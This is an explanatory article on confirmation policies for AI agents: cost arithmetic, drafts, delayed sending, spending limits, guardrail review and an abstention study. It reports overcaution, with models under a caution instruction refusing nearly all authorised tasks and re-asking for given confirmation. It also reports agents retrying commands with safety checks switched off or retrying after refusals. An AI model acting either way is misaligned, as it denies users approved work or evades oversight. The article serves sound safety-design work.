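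Users may be worse at catching mistakes that hurt somebody else. Suppose an email attachment contains a client's confidential figures on page 12, and a leak would cost the client $500. With p at 2% and w at 1, the expected harm is $10 per email. If users who see the draft notice the figures only 5% of the time, asking saves $0.50, barely enough to cover the interruption. The action is still dangerous, but asking the user does little to prevent the harm here, and scanning the attachment would probably do more.

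The rule also misses harm that the user intends or doesn't mind. If a user tells an agent to ask 60 restaurants for the same booking, the user wants every message sent, so p is close to zero and the agent never asks before sending one. A limit on the number of messages would protect the restaurants better.

### When the agent misjudges reversibility

The agent often has to guess whether it can get the money back. Let h be the chance that a $200 ticket is non-refundable. The expected amount at stake is $200 × h + $10 × (1 − h), and asking is worthwhile when this exceeds $35.71, which happens when h is above 13.5%. So the agent should ask unless it is at least 86.5% sure the ticket is refundable.

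The threshold is well below 50% because wrongly skipping the question costs more than asking it unnecessarily. If the agent wrongly assumes that the ticket is refundable and doesn't ask, it gives up an expected saving of $2.30, after subtracting the cost of the interruption. If it wrongly assumes that the ticket is non-refundable and asks, it wastes only $0.36.

A model that predicts reversibility therefore saves questions only if it is accurate enough. The agent can follow the label if one in ten tickets that the model calls refundable turns out not to be, but if one in five does, the agent should ask about those tickets too. Many of the guardrails tested on web and phone actions make errors at least one time in five. Opening the cancellation terms is usually less trouble than asking and can settle whether a ticket is refundable.

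The calculation treats picking the wrong ticket and misjudging its terms as independent, but a single misreading can cause both. An agent that confuses two fares may buy the wrong one and assume it has the other's refund policy. Wrong purchases are then more common among non-refundable tickets that the agent calls refundable, so the agent should ask the user sooner than the formula suggests.

### Drafts and delayed sending

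An agent can write an email and leave it in the drafts folder for the user to send. If the agent doesn't have permission to send email, it can't send the message even if it forgets to ask for confirmation. The user also sees the finished message instead of the agent's description of it.

Drafts take time, though, because the user has to open and send each message, including the many that contain no mistakes. Someone with 20 drafts waiting may press "Send" 20 times without reading. Drafts also don't work when the user may not respond in time, such as when a restaurant holds a table for ten minutes. If the agent drafts in a shared document, other people can see the text before the user approves it.

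Delayed sending holds a message in a queue and sends it automatically unless somebody stops it. Correct messages need no attention, and a stopped message never reaches the recipient. A one-hour delay gives the user much more time to stop a message than the 30 seconds Gmail allows, and it also lets a second model check the text.

The weakness of a delay is that silence counts as approval. Suppose users look at one queued message in ten and catch 70% of the errors they see, so that q, the chance of catching an error, is 7%. If an email has a 2% chance (p) of being wrong and would then cause $200 of damage, the delay saves $0.28 on average. Asking directly would save $2.80 but cost $0.50, so it is much better for this email. The delay is still better than nothing if waiting an hour costs less than $0.28. Urgent messages can't wait in a queue, and the user can't impose a delay on a shop or a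 booking system.

### Spending limits

A spending limit works even if the agent never asks for approval and the user never checks what it does. The payment service can enforce the limit outside the model, so a misleading web page can't get the agent to exceed it.

With the earlier numbers, the rule for asking suggests that the agent could make a purchase without asking if less than about $36 is at stake. It would also need a limit on the daily total, because ten purchases of $35 could lose $350 in a day without triggering a question, though the expected loss would be $7.

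A spending limit blocks good purchases as well as bad ones, and users who keep reaching it may raise it until it no longer protects them much. It also leaves messages and deletions unrestricted.

### Automatic review

In automatic review, a guardrail model decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. According to Anthropic, read-only tools in Claude Code, such as file search, skip this review. The reviewer blocks an agent that tries to share a script through a public website, because the user may consider the contents confidential. It also blocks an agent that responds to a failed safety check by repeating the command with the check switched off.

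Automated review is cheap and doesn't suffer from fatigue. If a review costs one cent and catches 30% of mistakes, it is worth running even on the refundable ticket, where it saves 0.02 × 0.30 × $10 = $0.06 on average.

OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑6 Astra* states that extra confirmation and automatic review further improved the results of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal computer-use test. The developer site Tenten reports that, with automatic review, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Sol, the weaker model, improved far more, as it also did with the confirmation policy.

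Review can also mean fewer questions for the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent gets an explanation and can often narrow the action or find a safer alternative, so only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures don't measure how often the reviewer is right.

The main weakness is that a reviewer lacks some of the user's knowledge. It may detect that a public link exposes a file, but a dinner reservation for the wrong Friday looks normal. If the reviewer and the agent are similar models, they may also make the same mistakes when reading a page. The test with blocked actions also showed that some agents try again after a refusal.

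### Abstaining under doubt

An agent can also stop when it lacks something it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three gaps, each with its own response:

- **Missing information.** The user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent asks for exactly those details.
- **An unverified state.** The agent can't tell whether an earlier step worked. It makes one limited check, then continues or hands the task to a person.
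- **Missing authority.** The next step creates a commitment that the user hasn't clearly approved. The agent states what it will do and asks.

Common tests of agents discourage asking the user, so an agent trained to do well on them learns to guess. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an earlier finding that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

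They tested abstention on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 tasks something necessary was missing, and in 24 the user had supplied and authorised everything. Seven models worked without any policy, with a written instruction to be careful, and with checks that ran outside the model before each tool call. A separate model, which couldn't see the agent's reasoning, judged whether the user had given permission. These are the results for five of the seven:

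| Model | Hazardous tasks blocked: no policy | Instruction | Outside checks | Authorised tasks completed: no policy | Instruction | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
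| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

The written instruction made GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse nearly everything, including tasks the user had clearly approved. They kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. For every model, the outside checks blocked more hazardous actions than the instruction did, and they let most authorised actions through.

The evidence is still limited, since there were only 24 authorised tasks and the 4.2% for GPT-4o represents a single completed task. The outside checks also prevented or discouraged Llama from completing a quarter of the authorised tasks, more than it had failed without any policy. In some of the hazardous tasks counted as unblocked, the agent declined by itself before reaching a check, so the real safety rate may be higher than the one in the table.

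The checks also depend on someone listing what each tool requires. That is manageable for a payroll system with a dozen functions, but an ordinary web page has no such list for its buttons. Abstention helps only when the agent or the check can detect that something is missing. An email to the wrong client can have a valid address, complete text and the user's permission to write to "the client", so none of the three gaps would show.
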